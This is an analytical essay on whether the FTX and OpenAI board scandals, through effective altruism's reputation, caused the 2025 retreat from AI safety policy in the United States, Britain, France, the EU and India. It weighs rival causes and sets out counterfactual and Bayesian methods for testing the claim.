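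But Sacks reportedly objected to slower releases, licensing by stealth and losing to China, and none of these objections depends on the scandals. Musk and Zuckerberg were also developing models that the government would have reviewed. No one in the published accounts of the May dispute brings up FTX or the OpenAI board. Even if the word "doomer" helped persuade Trump, it isn't clear that the scandals made it persuasive.

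The voluntary form of the measures has an even weaker connection to the attacks. Before Sacks made his call, the May draft already made submitting models voluntary and ruled out licensing, so the September campaign can't explain that choice. Voluntary agreements also aren't limited to governments that dislike effective altruists. AI developers made voluntary commitments at Seoul in 2024, when Biden was president and AI safety was still respectable.

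The attacks could have stopped Congress from passing a binding law that might otherwise have followed the accord. Nolan and Forlini report fears that the campaign could divide the parties as they begin to agree on AI rules. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that people inside the AI labs similarly worry that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. If that happens, Republicans who now favour testing will start to avoid the subject. The accord is only two months old, so it is too early to tell whether the attacks have prevented a law.

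### From 2026 back to 2025

Effective altruism's bad name could have affected policy in January 2025 even though it didn't prevent the federal safety measures of 2026. In January 2025 Trump was under little pressure to keep federal oversight. No AI model had frightened the NSA, and his party had promised to repeal Biden's order. If the bad name made officials a little less willing to listen, that might have mattered then. By the summer of 2026 the pressure for oversight was much stronger, and the same reluctance might have made no difference.

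The source of the warnings had also changed. In 2023, much of what officials heard about catastrophic AI risk came from EA-funded fellows and think tanks, and officials without technical training had to decide whether to trust them. In 2026, the NSA could run Mythos and see what it did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response. Reputation matters most when people can't check a claim for themselves, so EA's reputation could have influenced the 2025 decisions and then lost that influence a year later.

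The accord also can't refute the necessity claim, which is about the reversal of 2025. A bad reputation was evidently not sufficient to prevent oversight in September 2026, but it could still have been necessary for the earlier reversal. Trump's promise in Iowa in December 2023 is much better evidence against the claim.

The comparison is still useful because so much stayed the same between the two years. Trump was president throughout, Sacks had influence with him, and both men cited China and innovation as reasons to avoid rules. Effective altruism became no more popular with them. But AI models began breaking into computer systems, and the administration, which had dropped the word "safety" from an institute's name, asked for outside auditors. That makes it more likely that officials in 2025 were also responding mainly to how much danger they saw and how much they disliked regulation.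 It is weak evidence about their motives, since an official can ignore one warning and accept the next for unrelated reasons.

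## Other countries and rival causes

If the scandals caused the policy turn, governments that had little to do with effective altruism should have turned later than the United States, or not at all. France, the European Union and India are therefore useful tests. Britain is a harder case because effective altruists had a large part in its AI policy. All four were emphasising growth by early 2025 and had begun to do so before Trump won the election.

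### Britain, where the scandals were news

British journalists connected effective altruism, FTX and AI policy early. In April 2023 the left-wing outlet Novara Media published *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (2023). Two days before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) examined the government body that was about to become the AI Safety Institute. It listed members' EA funding and noted that a nonprofit with Paul Christiano on its board had received $5 million from FTX's fund. In December, Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) complained that "weirdos" had captured Westminster with money from Dustin Moskovitz and the "convicted crypto-fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried".

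If EA's reputation hurt AI safety anywhere outside the United States, it should have been in Britain. But after both scandals, the Labour Party campaigned in the July 2024 election, which it won, on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts. The Conservatives had never gone that far.

The turn towards growth began that month. On 26 July the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government's announcement, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, gave economic growth and better public services as the reasons. Clifford had led the preparations for Bletchley, so the government was not purging the people who had worked on safety. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the government announced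 the plan together with its next steps on regulating frontier AI, and evidently didn't yet see the two as alternatives.

Budget pressure made growth more attractive to Britain's Labour government. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told ministers that AI could bring growth and a more productive government. A year earlier, Hassabis had briefed the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on whether AI threatened human existence. Labour's ministers had just spent two months discovering how little money they had, and the Tony Blair Institute was estimating that AI could save £37 billion a year. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, remembered them thinking, "This is the way out of this problem." Dunn's account is very critical of the AI industry's influence and draws on interviews with dozens of officials,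 advisers and politicians, but it does not mention effective altruism.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the finished plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump revoked Biden's order. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, praised Sunak's government for founding the AI Safety Institute and promised to build on it, but complained that the Conservatives had focused on safety and left everything else to the market. He also said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", a retreat from the manifesto. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that ministers feared losing American investment. Its publisher, the Centre for the Governance of AI, has received EA money and was one of Ted Cruz's targets. Its staff were therefore well placed to notice a backlash against EA, though perhaps reluctant to write about one.

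On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said its work "won't change". The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Trump's officials had been complaining about both subjects, so the wording may have been meant for them. The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic, which would be an odd choice if ministers wanted to distance themselves from effective altruism.

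The institute kept its standing under its new name. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States to have received early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Britain's turn was a real change of emphasis, and AI safety lost a promised law because of it, but the field kept its main institution and the government still trusted the people who ran it.

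### France, which moved first

France is a cleaner comparison, since effective altruists seem to have had far less influence there than in London. It also moved earlier. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy agreed a joint paper on how the EU's AI Act should treat foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other AI products are built. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The news came out during the five days when Sam Altman was out of OpenAI. Three governments are unlikely to have negotiated a common position over one weekend, so the crisis probably played no part in the agreement.

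The following March, the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission set out the French view in *Our AI* (2024). It dismissed "the horror scenarios put forward by some" and said that today's AI would not end humanity. The commission feared economic decline. Only 10 of the world's 100 most valuable technology companies were European, and American investment in AI was 20 times French investment. The commission proposed spending €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Its members included Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, who both had a professional interest in light rules. Still, the commission also recommended a World AI Organization that would set binding standards.

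Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission, then became President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. In a podcast on Audioboom (2024), she said France had volunteered to host the next meeting after Bletchley and was calling it the "AI action summit". By July, more than three months before the American election, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was reporting that France had "deprioritized" the risks of frontier systems in favour of its own vision.

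French officials openly dismissed warnings about extinction. Bouverot opened the summit by saying it was time to move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI" (China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris*, 2025), and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" (RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*). Effective altruists had promoted the idea, but contempt for it need not reflect damage to their reputation, because a person can find it silly without knowing who pays for it. French officials didn't mention fraud, FTX or OpenAI's board in their complaints. Macron's own reason, according to *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (Hallam, 2025), was that Europe risked falling behind the United States and China.

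### The European Union and India

The EU finished its AI Act after both scandals and soon began to doubt it. In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy technology regulation, including the AI Act, for holding back innovation. At the Paris summit the following February, Macron promised to "simplify" the rules and said that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of public money, alongside €150 billion that companies had pledged (DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025)).

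In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It left in place the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. Those duties cover the catastrophic risks that effective altruists worry about most. If EA's bad reputation had driven the European retreat, we would expect the Commission to have cut those duties first.

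Effective altruism also has critics in Europe, but they object to it for different reasons than American critics do. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that campaigns on the social effects of AI, argues that EA and longtermism receive outsized resources because they fit the ambitions of Silicon Valley and its political allies, "especially from the current US administration". American critics instead attack EA as a front for Democrats. Since European critics link the movement to Trump and American critics link it to his opponents, it does not have a single bad reputation that could have pushed both continents the same way.

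India already favoured growth over AI regulation, so it had much less policy to reverse. Its government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not planning a law to regulate AI, and in March 2024 it approved a national programme, worth about $1.25 billion, to pay for computing power, training and start-ups. India co-hosted the Paris summit, and its own summit in 2026 continued its existing policy. India's example mainly shows that a government can put growth first without a scandal prompting it.

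### Were they following Washington?

If several governments make a similar change but the scandals were prominent in only some of them, something the governments had in common explains the change better than the scandals do. But that common factor may have been the influence of the United States. If the scandals turned the United States against AI safety and the other governments copied it, then the scandals caused the whole shift, even in countries where nobody had heard of effective altruism.

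The order of events can test this, because nobody can copy a decision that hasn't happened yet.

| Date | Where | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | India | Tells parliament it plans no AI law |
| Nov 2023 | France, Germany, Italy | Back codes of conduct for foundation models |
| Mar 2024 | France | Commission rejects "horror scenarios" |
| By May 2024 | France | Calls its meeting the AI Action Summit |
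| 26 July 2024 | Britain | Commissions its opportunities plan |
| Sept 2024 | EU | Draghi report |
| **5 Nov 2024** | **United States** | **Trump wins the election** |
| 13 Jan 2025 | Britain | Publishes the plan |
| **20 Jan 2025** | **United States** | **Trump revokes Biden's order** |
| 10–11 Feb 2025 | France, EU | Promise simpler rules and more investment |
| 14 Feb 2025 | Britain | Renames its safety institute |
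| Nov 2025 | EU | Commission proposes delaying high-risk rules |

Every government in the table had moved before the American election. In early 2024 the Biden administration still strongly supported the agenda that Britain had set at Bletchley, so France was moving away from Washington when it dropped that agenda. If European leaders expected Trump to win, that might explain moves made in July 2024, when he was a strong candidate and his party had just promised to repeal Biden's order, but it is a weak explanation for those made in November 2023. That expectation also fits poorly with Britain's case, because the government there was promising to regulate frontier AI in the same month that it commissioned the plan.

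The objection is much stronger after the election. Macron almost conceded it with the word "resynchronize." Britain renamed its institute within days of Vance's speech, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests it did so to match its allies' language. Trump's return may also have hurt Labour's frontier AI bill, since ministers who feared losing American investment had more reason to worry once he was president.

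Even then, other countries did not fully comply with American demands. RUSI cites a report in the Times that the Americans had insisted the Paris statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The published statement omitted existential risk but kept references to the UN, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but it complained that the text did not deal properly with "harder questions around national security". A British minister denied that the government was siding with the United States (eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*). That denial is weak evidence, but Britain's stated objection did differ from Vance's message.

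So Washington probably strengthened and sped up a movement that was already under way elsewhere. The OpenAI crisis was world news and could have influenced every government directly, but it didn't start the movement. Most of the rows in the table come after the crisis, but the three-country paper and India's statement came before it, and Britain's emphasis on light regulation is older still. Boris Johnson's government adopted a "pro-innovation" approach to digital technology in July 2021 and applied it to AI in July 2022, four months before FTX failed.

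Sunak's white paper of March 2023 still put growth ahead of emerging risks, and his £100 million AI taskforce was originally meant to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage adoption. He moved the taskforce towards safety that summer, after ChatGPT's success and public warnings from leading researchers. In Britain, the safety-first year of 2023 was the exception, and in 2024 the government partly returned to its earlier position. This history suggests that an explanation of the turn has to account for why alarm about AI faded, and may not have to account for anything else.

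### What the rival causes predict

None of this explains why the United States went further than the other countries and repealed its main safety policy. Five causes other than the scandals could explain the American reversal, and each should have left a different pattern.

| Cause | Timing | Countries | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| New president | Sudden, at the inauguration | United States | Repeal of Biden's policies, with Republican grievances attached |
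| Rivalry with China | Slow build-up, then a jump after DeepSeek's release | United States above all | Speed, chips, scrutiny of Chinese models |
| Investment and growth | Gradual, as the AI boom grows | Any country that hopes for an AI industry | Data centres and adoption; safety testing can stay |
| Industry lobbying | Close to particular bills | Wherever AI companies have influence | Fewer licences and less liability; voluntary testing can stay |
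| No AI disaster | Slow loss of interest, quick return after a scare | Everywhere | Measures against catastrophic risk weaken first |
| The scandals | After November 2022 or November 2023 | Where EA was prominent | EA-linked people and measures go first |

**The change of president** fits the American record best. The timing matches, and the complaints about censorship and "woke" AI were standard Republican ones. It can't explain what happened in France or Britain in 2024, but that doesn't matter if the question is only about the United States. It explains the repeal of Biden's safety order better than the greater emphasis on growth. Biden was opening federal land to data centres in his last week, so a Democratic successor would probably also have talked more about growth, while keeping the order.

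**China** was an American concern well before the scandals. A commission set up by Congress warned in 2021 that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before FTX fell. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and American investors took alarm a week later. R1 therefore cannot have caused either of Trump's January orders, which carried out a promise he had made more than a year earlier. It may well have influenced later events, including the mood at the Paris summit and the action plan in July.

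Fear of China is also compatible with different policies, and Biden combined it with safety rules. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that members of both parties agreed at a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America had to win. Republican Dusty Johnson worried that safety and speed were "conflicting values", but two of the witnesses wanted federal guardrails. The rivalry made it easier to argue against regulation, but it probably wasn't enough on its own to cause the policy turn, because it had existed throughout the period when regulation was popular.

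**Investment and growth** fit the pattern across countries better than any other cause on the list. France, Britain, the EU and India had different politics and different relationships with effective altruism, but their leaders all gave roughly this reason. The policies fit too, since Britain kept its tests while it sought data centres. In the United States, Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in data centres, shortly after taking office. However, this cause explains a change of priorities and not a repeal, since Britain wanted growth as much as any other country and saw no need to abolish anything to get it.

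**Lobbying** has a mixed record. The companies wanted lighter rules and got some of what they asked for in France and California, but they did not always win. Dunn reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained to Sunak's government that its focus on safety was "putting people off AI", and Sunak carried on. The companies also lost the Senate's 99–1 vote. The prediction about content is fairly accurate, though. In 2024 dozens of technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to preserve the US AI Safety Institute, which does voluntary testing. The Trump administration kept it running under another name, which suited the companies.

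**The absence of a disaster** is easy to overlook, but it could have reduced concern about AI risk without any scandal. In 2023 prominent people warned that AI could kill everyone. By early 2025 it had not, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots without obvious harm, and the warnings sounded less urgent. This explanation is more credible because people stated its main prediction, that a serious incident could revive concern, in advance. Writing for RUSI after the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that a major security incident with a powerful model might do so. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the House committee that an accident could bring a rush of extreme regulation. After Mythos and the hacking incidents in 2026, Washington moved back towards oversight, though in a much milder form than Clark had feared.

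The American and British institutes both kept their work on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and gave up or played down work on bias and other social harms. If officials had simply stopped believing in catastrophes, they should have dropped the weapons and cyberattack work first, so the prediction about content was wrong. One would expect the institutes' choices from a Republican administration and from allies trying to get along with it. A lack of disasters probably made the turn possible without determining its form.

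The scandals are least able to explain which countries changed course and which subjects survived the turn. Britain, where effective altruists had the most influence outside the United States, kept its institute and went on working with Anthropic. France, where they had less influence, changed course first. The subjects that survived best in Washington, London and Brussels were the ones that effective altruists had pushed.

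The causes in the table reinforced one another, so it would be a mistake to pick just one. The president was looking for something to repeal, industry wanted the repeal, competition with a rival country made it sound patriotic, and the public had no recent accident to worry about. The importance of each cause still varied by decision. The change of president was very likely enough by itself to bring about the revocation of Biden's order. Hope of economic growth is the best candidate for explaining the wider movement across countries.

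### A history without the scandals

One counterfactual assumes that Bankman-Fried ran FTX honestly, OpenAI's directors never dismissed Altman, and Trump still won the November 2024 election. It leaves out the possibility that the scandals affected the election result, but there is very little evidence that they did.

The counterfactual also depends on what would have happened to an honest FTX. It might have prospered, leaving its founder with billions to spend, or it might have shrunk quietly in the cryptocurrency slump of 2022, as many honest firms did. The second version is the better test because it removes the scandal without adding a fortune that never existed.

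In that world, Trump would almost certainly still have revoked Biden's order on his first day, since none of the reasons he gave depended on FTX or OpenAI. The replacement order three days later would have read much the same. Vance would still have gone to Paris and talked about opportunity, at a summit that France had named and planned for its own purposes. Starmer would still have launched his plan, since his budget would have been just as tight, and Draghi would still have worried about European productivity.

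The American institute would probably have been renamed without the scandals too. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes Kara Frederick, a conservative technology expert who later became a special assistant to Trump, saying in 2024 that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". This is evidence that the term's reputation was damaged before the reversal. But the term would most likely have been unpopular anyway, because conservatives had spent years objecting to the "trust and safety" teams that remove posts from social media. Howard Lutnick also gave censorship as his reason for the renaming.

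Some other decisions, such as Newsom's veto of SB 1047, might have gone differently without the scandals. If Ilya Sutskever and the safety-minded directors had still been at OpenAI, the company might have stayed neutral on the bill, and investors would have had one less story about fanatics destroying a company. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz would still have opposed the bill, so a veto would still have been more likely than not. If Newsom had signed it, California would have had a strict law a year earlier, and the 2025 fight over state regulation would have been about that law instead of a hypothetical one.

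Without Bankman-Fried, a few recommendations in the AI Action Plan might also have been friendlier to safety advocates, though it is difficult to name one. Sacks disliked regulation before he became interested in effective altruism, but Bankman-Fried gave him a more memorable villain and perhaps made it easier to persuade colleagues that safety advocates were acting in bad faith.

Congress never passed a law making the safety institute permanent before Trump took office, and it probably would not have done so without the OpenAI crisis either. Members of both parties were asking for more money for the institute in the winter of 2023–24, when the crisis might have weakened its support, and Congress passes very little technology legislation in any year. Still, this is the most plausible way in which a small loss of reputation could have had a large effect. If the crisis slowed the institute's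 supporters by a few months, or gave a hesitant senator an excuse to wait, it could have prevented a modest statute that Congress might otherwise have passed that year with the industry's support. Trump would have needed Congress to repeal such a statute.

Without the scandals, the American turn could have been harsher. If FTX had prospered, Bankman-Fried would probably have been one of the country's largest political donors in 2024. The committee he funded most heavily in 2022 spent all its money in Democratic primaries. With FTX intact, effective altruism would have had more money, more staff in Washington and a famous patron on the losing side of the election. Cruz and Sacks complained far more about the movement's wealth and influence than about its disgrace, so greater wealth and influence would have given them stronger grounds for complaint.

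## What evidence could settle the question

No one can observe how AI policy would have developed without the scandals, so any claim about it has to be argued. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, points out that anyone who explains a single event faces this problem. Without experiments, a researcher can test a suspected cause only by finding other cases that lacked it or by imagining the same case without it.

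There are too few real cases to settle the question. Fearon uses the statistician's idea of degrees of freedom, which is the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. If the result is negative, the cases can't separate the causes. The American reversal is one case with six possible causes (the scandals and their five rivals), which gives minus six. Adding Britain, France, the EU and India raises the result only to minus two. Answering the question therefore requires some imagined cases, but the imagining can follow rules.

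### Rules for imagining a different history

The best-known rules for judging counterfactuals come from Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Under these rules, a counterfactual should clearly specify a change and an outcome, and connect the two with steps that are consistent with one another. It should also alter as few historical facts as possible, agree with established theories and statistics, and imply something researchers can check in the real world.

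The OpenAI crisis is easy to remove from a counterfactual history without changing much else. If Ilya Sutskever had kept his complaints to himself, Altman would have stayed. The FTX fraud is harder to remove, because without it Bankman-Fried would also have lacked some of the money that made him important in Washington.

Philosophers call this a problem of cotenability, meaning that the imagined change must be compatible with the facts the rest of the argument relies on. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, describes a famous case that fails this test. The economist Robert Fogel estimated how America would have grown without railways, and assumed that cars would have arrived in their place. Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology for cars could also have built railways.

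The result of a counterfactual test can also depend on how the cause is removed. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what the author would have eaten for breakfast without oatmeal. If the children had finished it, the answer is bread, but if nobody had been shopping, there would have been no bread either. Virmajoki's solution is to remove the oatmeal and change nothing else in the kitchen. The OpenAI crisis needs the same care because it can be removed in two ways. The directors might never have dismissed Altman, or they might have dismissed him and kept him out. In the second case, people worried about AI risk would have been in charge of the company that made ChatGPT, and nobody knows how that would have affected effective altruism's reputation.

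Even if we could remove one event from the history without changing anything else, the outcome may be the same if another event would have had the same effect. Levy gives the example of a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965, which historians often treat as a cause of escalation in Vietnam. The national security adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." If OpenAI's directors had not acted in November 2023, they would still have distrusted Altman, so the fight might only have been delayed until 2024. David Sacks would still have had Dustin Moskovitz to point to without Bankman-Fried.

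Levy also recommends short causal chains, since each extra step could be wrong. Five steps that are each 80% likely have only a one-in-three chance of all happening. Biden's order was revoked more than two years after FTX failed, so it is easier to answer a question about a decision made sooner after the event, such as whether the OpenAI crisis delayed a law on the AI Safety Institute in early 2024.

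To compare the scandals and the election as causes, Fearon's method requires imagining one history in which the scandals happen and a Democrat wins in 2024, and another in which Trump wins without any scandals. The revocation is very unlikely in the first and very likely in the second, so the election was a much more important cause of that decision.

Not everyone accepts all these rules. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. That seems right, because removing ChatGPT and anything like it from 2023 would mean changing a lot of history, yet ChatGPT plainly affected AI policy. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that counterfactual arguments differ from ordinary historical ones only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, logic and the available evidence.

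Researchers can check such implications through process tracing, which means following a decision through documents and testimony to look for traces a suspected cause should have left. Stephen Van Evera's hoop and smoking-gun tests, which Andrew Bennett and David Collier also use, belong to this method. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) consider pass-or-fail tests too crude and prefer to ask how much more likely a clue is under one explanation than under a named rival.

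### Five places to look

The three versions of the scandal explanation predict different findings in each kind of record.

| Source | Would favour necessity | Would favour contribution | Would favour rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, transition and White House papers | A plan to keep Biden's order, abandoned because of the scandals | A measure that staff cut or delayed after someone raised them | The scandals appear only in talking points written after the decision |
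| Lobbying records | Officials reject the industry's case until a scandal, then accept it with nothing else changed | EA-linked groups lose more access than other safety groups | Both lose the same access, and lobbyists use EA only in public attacks |
| Interviews with officials | Decision-makers say they would have kept the order, and records from the time agree | An official identifies a vote or clause that changed | Officials say they had already decided and used the story to sell the decision |
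| Survey experiments | A very large drop in support among Republican officials, though this would not be enough alone | A reminder of the scandals lowers support for the same proposal | The reminder hurts the sponsor but not the proposal |
| Coded speeches | Supporters of safety rules reverse soon after a scandal and give it as their reason | Supporters who mention the scandals cool more than similar colleagues | Positions change first and mentions of EA follow |

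Campaign papers from late 2023 could be more useful than anything from the transition, because Trump promised that December to revoke Biden's AI order. If a draft speech from the eighteen days between the order and Altman's dismissal already contained the promise, the OpenAI crisis did not cause the promise. If someone added it in late November with a note about OpenAI's board, the necessity claim would have its first real support. For the AI Action Plan, researchers would need successive drafts with comments.

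These papers overrepresent the reasons that officials don't mind putting in writing. An official might leave out the scandals to avoid embarrassment, or mention them to please a superior who dislikes effective altruists. Most White House records stay closed to public requests until five years after a president leaves office, which means 2034 for Trump's. Lawsuits can make evidence public sooner, and Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has already produced much of the best testimony about the board crisis.

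The best **lobbying** records would be meeting logs, briefing notes and emails to staff, especially if they covered both EA-linked groups and other groups that wanted the same safety rules. Suppose each set of groups had 20 meetings with the same offices in the six months before the OpenAI crisis, and in the next six months the EA-linked groups had 8 and the others had 16. The other groups' drop of four would suggest that the offices had become less receptive to AI safety in general. The EA-linked groups would have lost 12 meetings, and their reputation might explain the additional eight.

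A drop in meetings might also mean that EA-linked groups had asked for fewer. Some groups could have gone uncounted because they played down their ties to EA, as many individual effective altruists told Rethink Priorities they were inclined to do after FTX. Briefing notes have a different bias, because lobbyists have an interest in exaggerating to their clients how well an argument worked.

For **interviews**, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this person said X", not as X itself. They imagine a president's adviser who says that a pension reform passed because the president won over the public. The adviser would probably say so if it were true, but might well say the same if the reform had passed because the president's chief of staff bribed legislators. If Sacks told a historian that FTX had turned Republicans against AI safety, the historian would learn little, because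 Sacks has reason to say so whether or not it is true. A Republican official who admitted having wanted to keep part of Biden's order would be more persuasive, because the admission could hurt the official.

Hindsight can also distort interviews. Levy cites evidence that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it was beforehand, so officials may now remember the reversal as more inevitable than it seemed. Interviewers could ask which options were under discussion at the time before mentioning the scandals. If nobody around Trump ever considered keeping the order, a history in which he keeps it would have to differ greatly from the actual one, which would weaken the claim that the scandals were necessary for the reversal.

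**Speeches** are numerous enough to analyze statistically. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments for remarks about AI and work. They used a language model to code whether speakers presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and which policy responses they wanted. Of those responses, 55.2% involved enabling and investing in AI, and 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it. Researchers could use the same method to track mentions of catastrophic risk, effective altruism, FTX and OpenAI's board.

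Researchers would need earlier data than Chueri and Törnberg's, which start in 2023, after FTX had failed. They would also have to account for the study's finding that governing parties are more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after controlling for party family, country and year. Republicans took over the White House and the Senate in January 2025, so a more positive tone from them might only reflect their move into government. The fairest test would follow the same legislators from early 2022 until the November 2024 election.

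The coding itself can introduce errors. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score AI policies separately for safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. Separating safety from national security would help, since Trump revived early access to models in 2026 on national security grounds. But they warn that results from commercial language models vary with the prompt and the model. Researchers should therefore fix their definitions in advance, check a sample by hand and hide each speech's date and party from the coder, though these steps would not show whether a politician was sincere.

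### An experiment on the EA label

A survey experiment could test whether a connection to effective altruism makes people like an AI safety proposal less. Everyone would read about the same proposal, such as compulsory testing before release, and the researchers would randomly vary only the description of its backers:

- No backer.
- A wealthy technology donor.
- A wealthy technology donor from the effective altruism movement.
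- The same donor, with a reminder that the movement's most famous donor went to prison for fraud.

The second version is included because Ted Cruz complained about Eric Schmidt's money as well as Moskovitz's. If it lowers support as much as the last two versions do, people dislike rich outsiders and the scandals have no additional effect. If the contribution claim is right, support should fall further in the fourth group. A researcher could add a fifth version about OpenAI's board.

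Only about 1–2% of Americans actually know what effective altruism is, so most voters in a survey would be reacting to the pleasant sound of the words. Legislators and their staff would be much better respondents, but they are few and busy. Hatz and colleagues got answers from about 500 local officials in each of their surveys. If researchers split a sample of that size into two groups, they could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. With four groups, the difference between any two would have to be about 18 points. (These figures assume support near 50%, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.) Researchers could therefore miss an effect large enough to decide a close vote in Congress.

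Rethink Priorities' surveys measured what people thought of effective altruism, not whether its backing changed their opinion of a law. An experiment run today would come after the September 2026 campaign against the movement, so any drop in support for a law backed by effective altruists might reflect what officials have said since the reversal. The experiment could not show how a Republican staff member would have reacted in January 2025.

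### Too few events and too few countries

Two popular statistical methods would not help much. One, the interrupted time series, extends the trend from before an event and checks whether later figures depart from it. It works best with many observations on both sides and no other big event at the same time. But FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and the OpenAI crisis came in the same month as the Bletchley summit, so monthly figures could hardly separate their effects. The summit declarations offer too few observations, since only one of the four came before the OpenAI crisis. The scandals may also have had a delayed effect, but nobody has specified how long the delay should be, and researchers who are free to choose the date will usually find a break somewhere.

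A synthetic control is an artificial comparison country, made by averaging several countries that an event did not affect. Researchers weight the countries so that the average resembles the affected country before the event. But news about FTX and OpenAI reached almost every country, and no average of Britain, France and India looks much like the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies. *When History Misleads*, a summary of work by Gary King and Langche Zeng, warns that when a counterfactual lies far outside the data, the answer can depend on the statistical model.

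The small number of countries also limits what a synthetic control could prove. Researchers usually repeat the calculation as if each comparison country had been the affected one, to see how unusual the real result is. With four comparison countries, the United States could at best rank first out of five, which would happen by chance one time in five. Meeting the usual 5% standard would take at least nineteen comparison countries.

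Comparing a few countries has another weakness. Sekhon criticises traditional case comparisons for considering only deterministic relationships, and recommends comparing conditional probabilities instead. France turned towards growth although effective altruists had little influence there. Its example disproves the claim that every government needed the scandals to change course, but it only makes it less likely that the US government needed them.

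### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule is a way of calculating how much less likely. It starts with the odds on a claim and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

The numbers below are illustrative guesses about the necessity claim, starting from even odds. The last row is hypothetical, since no such memo is known.

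| Evidence | Probability if necessity is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | New odds | Chance that necessity is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| Other countries made a similar turn | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The 2026 federal safety measures | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 16% |
| A private memo naming the scandals as the decisive reason | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 3.75 | 79% |

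Both real pieces of evidence count against necessity because they are more likely if it is false. The memo is unlikely either way, but finding it would greatly raise the probability of necessity because it is twenty times more likely if necessity is true. A complete search that found nothing would matter much less, lowering the probability only from 16% to 13%.

Even this memo would not settle the matter. Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, with every factor of ten adding 10, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, or a thousand to one, as decisive. The memo's ratio of twenty to one is 13 decibels. Its strength also depends heavily on the figure of 0.01. If officials sometimes blamed the scandals just to please their superiors, 0.05 might be fairer, and the memo would raise the chance only to 43%.

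A defender of the necessity claim could reasonably object to the other numbers. Other governments read the same news and watched Washington, so perhaps their turn had a probability of 0.6 if necessity is true and 0.8 if it is false. Mythos might have forced any administration to adopt the 2026 measures, which suggests probabilities of 0.5 if necessity is true and 0.6 if it is false. With these numbers, the odds of necessity after both pieces of evidence are 0.625, or about 38%, so the existing evidence still leans mildly against it. The original memo would then raise the odds to 12.5, or 93%.

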